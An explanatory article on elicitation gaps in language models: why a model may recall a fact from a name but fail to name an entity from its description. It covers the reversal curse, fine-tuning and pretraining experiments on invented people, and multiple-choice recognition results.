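# Elicitation gaps: when a language model knows about an entity but cannot name it

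## What an elicitation gap is

An elicitation gap is a difference between what a language model shows it knows under one way of asking and what it shows under another. Take a single fact: the rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A user can name the band and ask where it first played, or name the club and ask which band first played there. A model may get the place right and then, when the question runs the other way, offer some other band or no band at all. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use this pair of questions to make a point about scoring. An ordinary accuracy score marks the second answer wrong and leaves open whether the model lacks the fact or has it and fails to get at it. (The pair is an illustration, not a test result. Oasis are famous enough that a current model may well get both right.)

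### How a model holds a fact and gives an answer

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The resulting weights make "Boardwalk", the venue of Oasis's first gig, a likely continuation after certain runs of text, but they contain no entry for Oasis with a field for the first gig. Saying that a model "stores" a fact is shorthand for something like this.

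Answering a question uses the same prediction. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a question q and an answer made of tokens t1 to tL, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(t1, …, tL | q) = P(t1 | q) × P(t2 | q, t1) × … × P(tL | q, t1, …, tL−1)

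The probability of each token in a name depends on the tokens before it, so the first token matters more than its length suggests. A model that starts writing the wrong band's name will usually finish it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Llama-3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, using trivia questions. The researchers measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply afterwards, as expected, since the start of a name narrows down the rest. Most of the available sign of an error was also at the first token. Entropy there separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer did, while entropy at the second or third token did much worse.

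The formula also shows how a model can answer one question about a fact but fail another about the same fact. One answer depends on the probability of "Boardwalk" after a question containing "Oasis", and the other depends on the probability of "Oasis" after a question containing "Boardwalk". The model computes these probabilities from different inputs, so the first can be high while the second is low.

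Researchers usually study such gaps with *closed-book* questions, which the model answers from its weights alone, without search or documents. A model with a search engine could look up who played at the Boardwalk, so its answer would be weak evidence of what its weights contain. Calderon and colleagues limit their claims to short questions answered without external tools. Most of the evidence on elicitation gaps has the same limit, so it may not apply to long answers or to models that can search.

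### Cues, recall and recognition

A *cue* is the information the model is given to answer from, such as a name, a description, a passage of writing, an image, or the first letters of the answer. A *property question* gives an entity's name and asks for a fact about it ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"). A *naming question* gives facts about an entity and asks for its name.

A naming question can run in either direction. A *forward question* follows the order in which the training text mentions the two entities, and a *reverse question* inverts it. "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is a reverse question if the text reads "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", but a forward question if it reads "The Boardwalk hosted the first gig by Oasis". The best-known result about direction is the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails on questions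 that give B and ask for A. It is relevant to naming because descriptions so often follow names in print. Calderon and colleagues determine the direction of each fact from the Wikipedia passage they took it from. They treat the entity that appears first as the subject, and a question that asks for the subject is a reverse question.

Three more terms come from the study of human memory. *Encoding* is the storage of a fact in the weights. Nobody can read a fact directly off the weights, so researchers must infer encoding from the model's behaviour (for example, it can complete the passage in which the fact appeared) or from its internal states. *Recall* is producing a stored fact in answer to a question that does not contain it. *Recognition* is picking out, or scoring highly, a correct answer that someone supplies. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a plain-language account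 of the same research, describes recall as retrieval "without external cues". That is a little loose, since a question is itself a cue, though one that leaves out the answer.

The table sets out two idealised models, one with a gap and one that is plainly ignorant of the fact. It contains no measurements.

| Model | Cue | Produce the answer | Choose among four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a gap | The name: "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | Right | Right |
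| Has a gap | The description: "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk in Manchester?" | Wrong, or no answer | Right |
| Ignorant | The name | Wrong, or no answer | Right about one time in four |
| Ignorant | The description | Wrong, or no answer | Right about one time in four |

The figure of one in four rests on a principle that clinicians use to detect feigned impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who truly cannot answer forced-choice questions will score at chance. A score well below chance indicates that the person knows the right answers, because consistently avoiding them requires knowing which they are.

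The principle is useful only under two conditions. First, a tester needs repeated trials or many facts, because a single correct choice is very weak evidence when guessing produces one a quarter of the time. Second, the wrong options have to be plausible. If three of the four "bands" are football clubs, a model can pick the fourth without knowing anything about the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues matched their wrong options to the right one by type and theme, asked each question eight times, and shuffled the options so that the right answer appeared exactly twice in each of the four positions.

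Real gaps are differences in rates, and they are less stark than the table. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question ran forward and 74% when it ran in reverse, without generating any reasoning before the answer. When the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models tested and about equally hard for the other four.

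This is good evidence that the model doesn't simply lack the knowledge. But the options include the name, so a model that links Oasis to the Boardwalk only in that order could recall where each band first played and choose the one that fits. Success at recognition therefore shows that the model holds some usable link between the two entities, but not that the link runs from the description to the name.

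Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, sorted 200 ordinary nouns in much the same way for three small models. Each model was first given a description of an object and asked to name it. A separate test gave the word and asked the model to choose its description from four options: the right one, one of a closely related object, and two from unrelated fields. The items were then divided into those the model named, those it ⁠failed to name but matched to the right description, and those where it did neither. The matching test used two scoring rules, and items on which they disagreed were marked unclear and left out. Any sorting of this kind will produce some unclear items, because the line between a gap and ignorance depends partly on how strict the recognition test is.

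### Four reasons for a missing name

If a model gets the Boardwalk question wrong, the simplest explanation is that it never learned the fact. The fact may have been absent from the training text or too rare in it, or the model may have been too small to retain it. In that case, the model should also fail the property question and the multiple-choice question. Calderon and colleagues call this an empty shelf and suggest more training data or a larger model as remedies.

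The model may instead store the fact but fail to recall it when asked this question. This is a *recall failure* (the "lost keys" of the paper's title). More training text is a less obvious remedy here, and the paper suggests later stages of training and letting the model reason before it answers. The two cases look identical in a list of wrong answers, so the tester needs a second cue to tell them apart.

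A model can also be marked wrong because the question has more than one correct answer. The expected answer to "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is Oasis. But Northside, also from Manchester, reportedly made their live debut at the same club, and the Clash played their first gig in Sheffield, at a venue that has also been called the Boardwalk. A model that answers "the Clash" is arguably correct but will still lose the mark. Naming questions are prone to this in a way that property questions are not, because many bands can play their first gig at the same club, but each band has only one first gig.

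To judge whether a set of scores shows an elicitation gap, readers need to know how the testers handled descriptions that fit several entities. Calderon and colleagues checked every question with a language model connected to Google Search and dropped those that drew several answers or a request for clarification. If one question about a fact failed, they dropped the fact and all its questions. Writing and filtering the questions reduced about 5,000 candidate facts to about 2,200, and a manual check left 2,150.

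Finally, the model may decline to answer, saying that it is not sure or that it does not identify people. It may do this whether it knows the name fully, partly or not at all, so counting the reply as an error treats caution as ignorance. Calderon and colleagues labeled unattempted or unverifiable answers separately and graded each question as c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct responses out of eight and i the number of incorrect ones. This keeps refusals from counting as errors, but a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get a perfect grade. In their data, responses outside the correct and incorrect labels made up less than 5% of the total, and other ways of handling them changed the results very little. The share could be far larger on questions about private individuals, or other topics that models are trained to treat cautiously, and the choice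 of formula would then matter a good deal.

These reasons can combine. A model might decline to answer because it recalls the name only weakly, and an ambiguous description can make weak recall fail.

### The same term in capability evaluation

People who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities use "elicitation gap" more broadly, to mean the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance someone could get from the same system with more skill or effort. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) traces the idea to Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), three organisations that evaluate advanced models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques for closing such a gap, including better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several responses, and programs that guide a model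 through repeated attempts.

METR (2024) made an early measurement by running GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering. The raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of them. A version that OpenAI had trained further, partly to follow instructions, succeeded on 30% with the same simple agent program. METR then raised this to 38% by working on prompts, tools and selection among candidate actions, but the increase was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from OpenAI's further training rather than METR's elicitation, though METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

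*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that a capability evaluation gives a lower bound, set by what the tester's prompts, tools and budget could elicit. The bound is reliable only if the scoring is accurate, and METR's guide for evaluators warns that elicitation can also overestimate a model if testers dismiss real failures as spurious.

A naming gap resembles the elicitation gap in capability evaluations, but it is narrower and easier to measure. Performance on naming questions gives a lower bound on what the model has stored, much as performance on tasks gives a lower bound on what it can do. Capability evaluators compare a measured score with a ceiling that nobody has observed, whereas both scores in a naming gap are measured. Evaluators may also add tools or retrain the model, so some of the gain can come from outside the original weights. A closed-book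 comparison of two cues changes only the cue, which makes it easier to conclude that the model already had the knowledge. However, if a model names more bands after a better cue, that does not show whether it would write better code with better tools.

### The parallel with human memory

Psychologists have studied the experience of having a word on the tip of the tongue experimentally since 1966, when Roger Brown and David McNeill gave people definitions and asked for the words. Sometimes a participant could not produce a word but felt sure of knowing it, and could often report part of it, such as the first letter. In 1965, J. T. Hart had studied the *feeling of knowing*, people's sense that they would recognise an answer they cannot recall, which is often right. Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson introduced the principle of *encoding specificity* in 1973. As Sok and colleagues summarise it,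 a cue helps to the extent that it matches the stored target.

People can sometimes recall a word that they fail to recognise, so recognition is not simply an easier form of recall. In experiments following Tulving and Thomson, participants studied pairs such as glue and chair, failed to recognise "chair" as a word they had studied, and then produced it when given "glue". Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, ran a similar experiment with famous surnames. Twenty-four students circled the names on a list that they recognised as belonging to a famous person, then filled in surnames from cues such as "Author of The Last of the Mohicans: James Fenimore".

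With common surnames like Cooper, students had failed to circle about a third of the names they could recall. With surnames like Kierkegaard, where a student was likely to have heard of only one bearer, this happened in 1.4% of cases (two instances). The effect therefore seems to need an ambiguous cue. "Cooper" by itself may bring to mind a neighbour, and the description makes clear which Cooper is meant. The Boardwalk problem is similar, except that the ambiguity there is in the description.

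Researchers who compare this gap in language models to tip-of-the-tongue states in people present the comparison as an analogy. Sok and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments and do not claim a shared mechanism, and Calderon and colleagues do not claim that models have human-like cognitive processes. Cárdenas Piepereit is the most specific about the analogy's limits. Theories of speech production explain tip-of-the-tongue states by separate stages, in which a speaker first selects a word and then retrieves its sound, but a language model has no separate stage for the form of a word. His study also did not measure anything like a feeling of knowing. Both people and models can fail to produce a name yet succeed on a related choice, but very different mechanisms could produce this pattern.

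## Experiments that train a fact in one direction and test it in the other

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often Oasis and the Boardwalk appeared in GPT-5's training text, or which name usually came first. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts, training a model on them in one order, and testing it in both. Two groups did this in 2023 and published within days of each other. Both found that a model that answers well in the trained order almost never answers correctly in the other.

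### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent people with descriptions meant to be unique, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about these people. (Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of text.) Since the people don't exist, GPT-3 could only have learned about them from those sentences.

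The facts came in three groups of 30. In the first group the name always preceded the description, and in the second it always followed. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers never tested the model on this last group. They included it to give the model a chance to learn that statements of this kind also hold in reverse. Every fact had 30 wordings per order, which made 3,600 documents, and no document mentioned more than one celebrity.

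The test used ten new wordings for each fact. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the expected answer.

| Order in the training text | Question gives the description and asks for the name | Question gives the name and asks for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% partly reflects the scoring, since a model is more likely to reproduce a name word for word than a whole description. The bottom row is more surprising, because a model trained with the description first could name people almost perfectly but could not describe them. So names were not especially hard to produce in this experiment. Both naming questions and questions that gave the name were easy only when they followed the order used in training, and models failed at them in reverse.

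A model that scores zero could still have learned a weak link, because the right name might be its second or tenth most likely answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a random wrong name. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the wrong one (values closer to zero mean higher probability). Across twelve runs with four sizes of model, they found no statistically significant difference. Each run compared only 30 pairs, so the tests could have missed a small effect, but the wrong name was slightly ahead in eleven of the twelve runs.

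The paper argues that learning to predict text should be enough for a model to generalize from "A is B" to "B is A", even if it isn't expected to draw logical conclusions. People vary the order in which they state things, so a text that contains "A is B" is more likely than others to contain "B is A". A model that had learned this pattern would give "B is A" a higher probability after training on "A is B", but GPT-3 did not.

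The researchers tried to eliminate the failure by varying the fine-tuning settings, repeating the test on Llama-1 (a family of open models from Meta), and enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each. On the larger set, the smallest GPT-3 model named 99.9% of the people whose descriptions had come before their names in training, but its scores in the reverse direction stayed at zero.

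"The Reversal Curse" also describes a test that used instructions instead of biographical facts. Some Llama-1 models were trained on instructions that put the question first ("answer this question with this answer"), and others on instructions that put the answer first ("give this answer when you see this question"). When asked the questions, the models trained with the question first got more than 80% right, while those trained with the answer first got less than 7%, which the researchers attribute to chance. They acknowledge that a negative result like this is hard to prove, because an untested setup might have worked.

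### When the fact is in the prompt

The same models easily reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, followed by a statement about one of the celebrities, and asked for the same fact in the other direction. Every model size scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction.

This result rules out the simplest explanations, because it shows that GPT-3 can parse the reverse question, write the names, and infer that if Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. The failure must come from what training stored in the weights or from how the model retrieves it, so a search tool that puts the right article in the prompt should fix most of the problem.

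The test was easy, though, because the right name came just before the question and the prompt contained only a few other names. A model could have done well by copying the nearest name. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the test harder. They put the entire set of celebrity sentences into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, and compared the probability of the right name with those of three wrong ones. The model was right nearly every time, which copying the nearest name can't explain.

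Weaker models may fail to reverse a relation even when the prompt states it. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, was given a sentence stating who was whose father and still tended to favour a wrong name when completing the relation in reverse. The smallest GPT-3 model isn't large either, so its three worked examples may have helped it considerably.

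### Synthetic biographies and inverse search

Fine-tuning a finished model on 90 invented facts does not closely resemble pretraining, the long first phase in which a model starts from random weights and learns most of what it knows from enormous amounts of text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied pretraining by training models from scratch on made-up biographies.

Their basic set contained biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography had one sentence each for the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Software wrote each sentence from one of about 50 templates, and the name always came at the beginning.

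The researchers split the people into two halves. The model read everyone's biography but saw practice questions and answers about only one half, and the test questions were about the other half. Since the model had already seen this type of question in practice, unfamiliarity with it couldn't explain a failure on the test.

When the question gave the name, success depended heavily on how varied the biographies were. With one biography per person, always in the same sentence order, the model retrieved attributes with an average accuracy of just 9.7%. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, the figure was over 96.6%. (Mixing the practice questions into pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, gave more than 85% even with a single biography.)

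Allen-Zhu and Li call the opposite task, naming a person from their attributes, *inverse search*. They tried ten versions, ranging from the hardest, which gave only a birth date and asked for the full name, to the easiest, which gave all six attributes and asked for just the first name. Accuracy was near zero on all ten.

Some of these questions are ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge. They drew birth dates from 67,200 possibilities for 100,000 people, so many people share a date. By simple arithmetic, a system that found everyone with the right birth date and picked one at random would still name the intended person about half the time. Two people would almost never match on all six attributes. The near-zero accuracy is therefore far lower than ambiguity alone would produce.

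Inverse search accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers scaled up to five million people, each described in a practically unlimited number of wordings, and to models 5.5 times larger, built on three designs (GPT-2, Llama and Mistral). Varied wording had raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6% when the question gave the name, but it didn't help models find the name.

Shuffling the six sentences of the biography had no effect, but it also left the name at the front. In another version, the full name replaced every pronoun, so it appeared in all six sentences. The name then often came after some of the attributes, but the model still failed. This is probably because the model had already read the name once by the second sentence and could predict it by copying, without using the birth date.

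Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li put the *first* appearance of the name after some of the attributes, in the second sentence, the third, or at the end. A biography then began, for example, "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gave the name later. Asking for the name after training on text in that order is no longer inverse search, and they include it only for comparison. It does show that these models could learn to go from attributes to a name when the training text presented them in that order.

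### Celebrities and their parents

The best-known figures on the reversal curse come from a test on real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It could name the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers then gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 knew that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not say who her son was.

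GPT-4 is several generations old, and these scores are now mainly of historical interest. They are also hard to compare directly. The 33% counts a pair as a success if GPT-4 answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. (A figure caption in the paper gives 28%, perhaps an average over the attempts.) The 79% is a share of all the parents GPT-4 was asked about, while the 33% is a share of the 1,573 pairs left after the researchers dropped every parent GPT-4 had failed to name.

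Choosing only pairs in which GPT-4 could name the parent exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it selects for lucky answers in that direction only. Nobody ran the selection the other way, starting from parents whose famous child GPT-4 could name. But luck is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 could name the child in only one in three of these pairs. GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models, which weren't used to choose the pairs, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

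The more serious difficulty is that the two questions differ in several ways besides direction. Tom Cruise is much more famous than his mother. His name appears in many contexts in the training data and hers in very few, and a model might do badly with any question that starts from such a rare name. Fame is also correlated with word order, since articles about film stars mention the star first and the parents later, and few people write articles about the parents.

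A small experiment in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) separates the effect of training direction from the effect of fame. The researchers paired real-life names at random as husband and wife or as parent and child, so neither side was systematically more famous. They then trained a language model on the relation in one direction, and its accuracy in the other direction stayed at zero.

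GPT-4 may also have known some of the answers and withheld them. Berglund and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about individuals, and that the model may have extended this caution to the parents of celebrities. The prompt also made abstaining easy, because it included an instruction to answer "I don't know" where appropriate and a worked example that gave this answer to a question about a woman called Kathy Pratt. The 33% figure does not separate wrong names from abstentions. To avoid this problem, the researchers tested Llama-1 models that had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or withhold information. They measured the probability these models gave to the right name, and the gap was still there.

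The reverse question can also have several correct answers, as the Boardwalk question did. One of the worked examples gives Sarah Johnson as the mother of the actor Aaron Taylor-Johnson, but many other women share that name. The ten attempts per question allowed for the celebrity's siblings, but not for the children of other Sarah Johnsons. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that swapping A and B does not always produce a valid reverse question. If the original fact doesn't determine the answer, the swapped question tests something other than recall of that fact.

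Nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. If that text often mentioned Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son, then GPT-4's failure to name him when given her name has nothing to do with reversal. The third of pairs that it got right could reflect real reversal, or training text that named the parent first. For this reason Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from the celebrity test tentative and don't treat it as a direct test of the reversal curse.

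The experiments on invented people deal with all four problems. Names and descriptions appear equally often, so neither is better known. The GPT-3 models were not trained to withhold names, and a comparison of probabilities would reveal a name that a model rated likely but did not write. Each description is unique to one person, or very nearly so in the biographies. The researchers wrote every sentence about these people, so they know whether the name or the description came first. Word order alone is therefore enough to produce a complete failure. These experiments don't show how much of GPT-4's drop from 79% to 33% came from word order.

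### Real text with a known order

Some real text also avoids most of these problems. Allen-Zhu and Li ran several such tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 and report the results in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a shortened conference version of their earlier paper.

The experiment closest to a naming question used Wikipedia biographies of 4,779 people, selected because GPT-3.5 could supply their birth dates. GPT-4 gave the birth date with 99% accuracy when told a person's name, occupation and birthplace, but gave the name with 42% accuracy when told the birth date, occupation and birthplace. Answers with only the first name or surname correct got half a mark. Unlike the celebrity test, where the reverse questions started from an obscure relative, this experiment asked about the same person in both directions, so a difference in fame between two people can't explain the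 gap. The order in which the training text gave these facts is unknown, although biographies tend to open with the name.

The sentences of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* come in the same order in every complete copy, so the order in which a model sees them is known. Given one sentence, GPT-4 could supply the next 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Neither privacy nor fame explains this gap. Hardly anyone can recite a novel backwards either, so the result is not a serious mark against the model.

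Chinese idioms allow a fairer comparison with people. Allen-Zhu and Li removed one character from each of 2,244 common four-character idioms. GPT-4 correctly filled in the last character 90.6% of the time but the first only 17.6%, even though it could see the other three in both cases. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would get more than 80% of the first characters right. They did not measure this, but it seems unlikely that the true figure is anywhere near 17.6%.

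### Replications on newer models

The conference version adds that the failures persisted in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B in October 2024, and later in Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7. This is weak evidence that these models fail at inverse search in particular, because Allen-Zhu and Li give individual examples without success rates, and some of the examples test other tasks, such as saying whether somebody was born in an odd year.

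Controlled replications are more informative. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities and scored the right name against three wrong ones. The fine-tuned model almost never picked the right name, far below the 25% expected by chance. It always preferred names that had come at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the description said, and the right names had only ever come at the beginning. Accuracy below chance can be a sign of hidden knowledge, but here the cause was this simpler preference for position.

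This raises the objection that the models in all the name-first experiments may link the description to the name but have never learned to write that name after other text. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested the invented celebrities again with added training examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to give a random name from the list, with no description, so that it had practice in producing the names. They then tested it on 30 people whose names it had never had to produce from a description. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed completely, even with up to 16 attempts per question. Training the model to reason before answering helped somewhat, but putting the facts in the prompt worked better.

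Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested another possible explanation, that earlier models had seen too few reversals to learn the general pattern. They trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts, showing it 19,800 in both orders and the other 200 in one order only. When they asked for those 200 in reverse, its accuracy was near zero. They got much the same result when they fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small open model that Google released in 2025, on the invented celebrities. These results apply to models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token. Models trained to fill in masked words did much better.

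The original finding has held up well, at least on small and mid-sized models. None of these replications used a company's largest model, which would be expensive to fine-tune and often impossible for outsiders. One qualification probably matters for real knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini on an invented taxonomy, in which 110 kinds of animal and object had properties and belonged to wider categories, and the model did somewhat better than chance at reversal. A likely reason is that other facts gave it an indirect route to the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and that eagles have wings may get from eagles to birds by way of the wings, without reversing the first fact.

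Facts about real people and places usually have plenty of neighbours like this, and large training sets often state the same fact in several orders. That would explain why recent models do so much better on real facts than on invented ones. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5's recall was lower for reverse questions than for forward ones, but far from zero. The facts about invented celebrities appeared in only one order and had no neighbours. Among real facts, the obscure ones probably come closest to this, since few people have written about them and most of those writers probably put the name first.

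## Why training leaves the path to the name weak

A sentence that puts a name before a description trains a model to predict the description from the name. The model also learns to predict the name, but only from the words before it, which don't include the description. This explains much of the reversal curse. It is harder to explain why so little of what the model learns in one direction carries over to the other, since it uses the same weights for both.

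### What one sentence teaches

Take the invented fact "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and suppose that it opens a document. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −log P(t1) − log P(t2 | t1) − … − log P(tL | t1, …, tL−1)

The first few terms cover the name. Reducing them makes "Daphne" a little more likely at the start of a document and "Barrington" more likely after "Daphne". The other terms cover the rest of the sentence, and reducing them makes "director" more likely after "Daphne Barrington is the", and so on through the title. Grouped this way, the loss is:

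loss = −log P(name) − log P(description | name)

P(name | description) doesn't appear in the loss, so training on this sentence can change it only as a side effect. Lv, Zhang and colleagues gave this explanation in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), soon after the first experiments.

Training could still have strengthened the path to the name as a side effect, because every update changes weights that the model also uses for other predictions, which is how models generalize. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* includes a simplified case in which this side effect is exactly zero, adapted from an earlier proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2024). The model has one layer, and the name A and the description B are single tokens. It stores its knowledge in a table Y, where the entry Y[B, A] measures how strongly seeing A supports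 B as the next token. Training on the text "A B" raises Y[B, A] and lowers the other entries for A. The entries used when the model sees B don't change, because the model never had to predict anything after B. If the table starts at zero, P(B | A) approaches 1, while P(A | B) stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary, the same as a random guess.

The proof doesn't cover real models, which have many layers, split names into several tokens, and start fine-tuning from pretrained weights. But it predicts the same pattern that Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3, where the right name was no more probable than a random wrong one.

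### How a name leads to its facts

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention layers copy information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then transform each token's numbers separately. In a left-to-right model, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Mor Geva and colleagues studied in 2023 how such models recall facts. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026), they found that a model gathers an entity's attributes at the tokens of its name, before it has processed the words that show which attribute the sentence needs, and selects the attribute later. In "Daphne Barrington is the director of", the model gathers what it has stored about Barrington at the end of her name, then selects the film at the final "of".

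To answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", the model would have to use the title as the key. Training on name-first sentences doesn't teach it to retrieve "Daphne Barrington" from the title, because the title was followed by a full stop or an unrelated sentence. Descriptions can be keys in principle, since GPT-3 named nearly all the invented people whose descriptions had come first in training. Left-to-right models can therefore express a reverse association if the text presents it in the order of the question, so Guo and colleagues' claim that they cannot natively do so seems too strong.

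Experiments that edit facts support the same conclusion. Researchers can change a model's answer about an entity by altering the feed-forward weights that respond to its name. According to Guo and colleagues, the model then gives the new answer after close copies of the edited sentence, but not reliably after paraphrases or reverse questions. On BAKE, a benchmark that includes reverse questions, published editing methods for left-to-right models improve reverse answers by less than three percentage points. If the model used a single stored fact to answer both forward and reverse questions, editing that fact should have changed both answers.

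### Finding the name by going forwards

A model that has learned only P(name) and P(description | name) still has enough to identify the person, at least in theory. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(name | description) = P(name) × P(description | name) ÷ the sum of this product over all names

Suppose that only three people could plausibly fit a description. The figures below are invented.

| Candidate | P(name) | P(description) given the name | Product | Share of the total |
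|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 88% |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 6% |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 6% |

The first name is the rarest, and based on P(name) alone it would get only about 3% of the total. It ends up the most probable because the description is 150 times as likely after it as after the second name, and 300 times as likely as after the third.

A program could use an ordinary language model to find the name that fits a description. It would put each name in front of the description, record the model's probability for the description, multiply it by P(name), and choose the name with the largest product. Training on name-first text improves the model's estimates of both probabilities.

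Ordinary generation does nothing of the sort. The model reads the question and computes probabilities for the next token in one pass, with no list of candidates and no loop over them. The search would also be expensive. For the 100,000 people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, it would take 100,000 scorings to answer a single question, unless something first narrowed the field. (Text that a model generates before answering can supply a few candidates, which is one reason that thinking helps.)

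A model can have the right numbers in the table and still give the right name a low probability when asked. The laws of probability allow this because "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" and "The director of… is Daphne Barrington" are different texts, and a model can give one a high probability and the other a low one. Applying Bayes' rule to the first text gives the probability of its missing opening, as in "___ is the director of…", but the answer to a reverse question is the ending of a different text.

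Another way to get from later words to earlier ones is to train a second model that reads from right to left. *BayesPrompt* (2026) describes such a model and stresses that it isn't a transformation of the forward model. The second model needs separate training on text with the tokens in reverse order.

### What supplied names reveal

A multiple-choice question supplies the candidate names for this search, so a model that can only recall facts from a name can still choose the right name, as in the Boardwalk question.

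An experiment by Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, illustrates this. They fine-tuned six small and mid-sized chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, introducing some celebrities with the name first and others with the description first. They then asked each question in two forms, open-ended and multiple choice with four options. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. The open-ended score is the share of expected words that appeared in the response, and the multiple-choice score is accuracy, for which guessing would give 25%.

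| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

After name-first training, the models could hardly ever produce a name from a description, but they chose the right name from a set of options about 65% to 78% of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand that the name and description belong together. The result would be explained just as well if the models retrieved the description for each name offered and picked the one that matched.

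The bottom row is more surprising. These models could name a person from a description almost every time, but they did no better than chance when the same question came with four options, including the name they would otherwise have given. Forward lookup predicts this failure, because a model that starts from the four names finds nothing when its description-first training never taught it to go from a name to a description. If the models were instead choosing the name that had appeared alongside the description in training, they would have done well, since the two appeared together just as often in both training orders.

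To see where the models started, Lin and colleagues asked four of them to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. Even when the question gave a description and asked for a name, 70.5% to 97.4% of the facts the fine-tuned models wrote had a name as their subject. When asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", one model wrote that Xavier Pendleton did and chose him, although the right answer, Uriah Hawthorne, was also an option.

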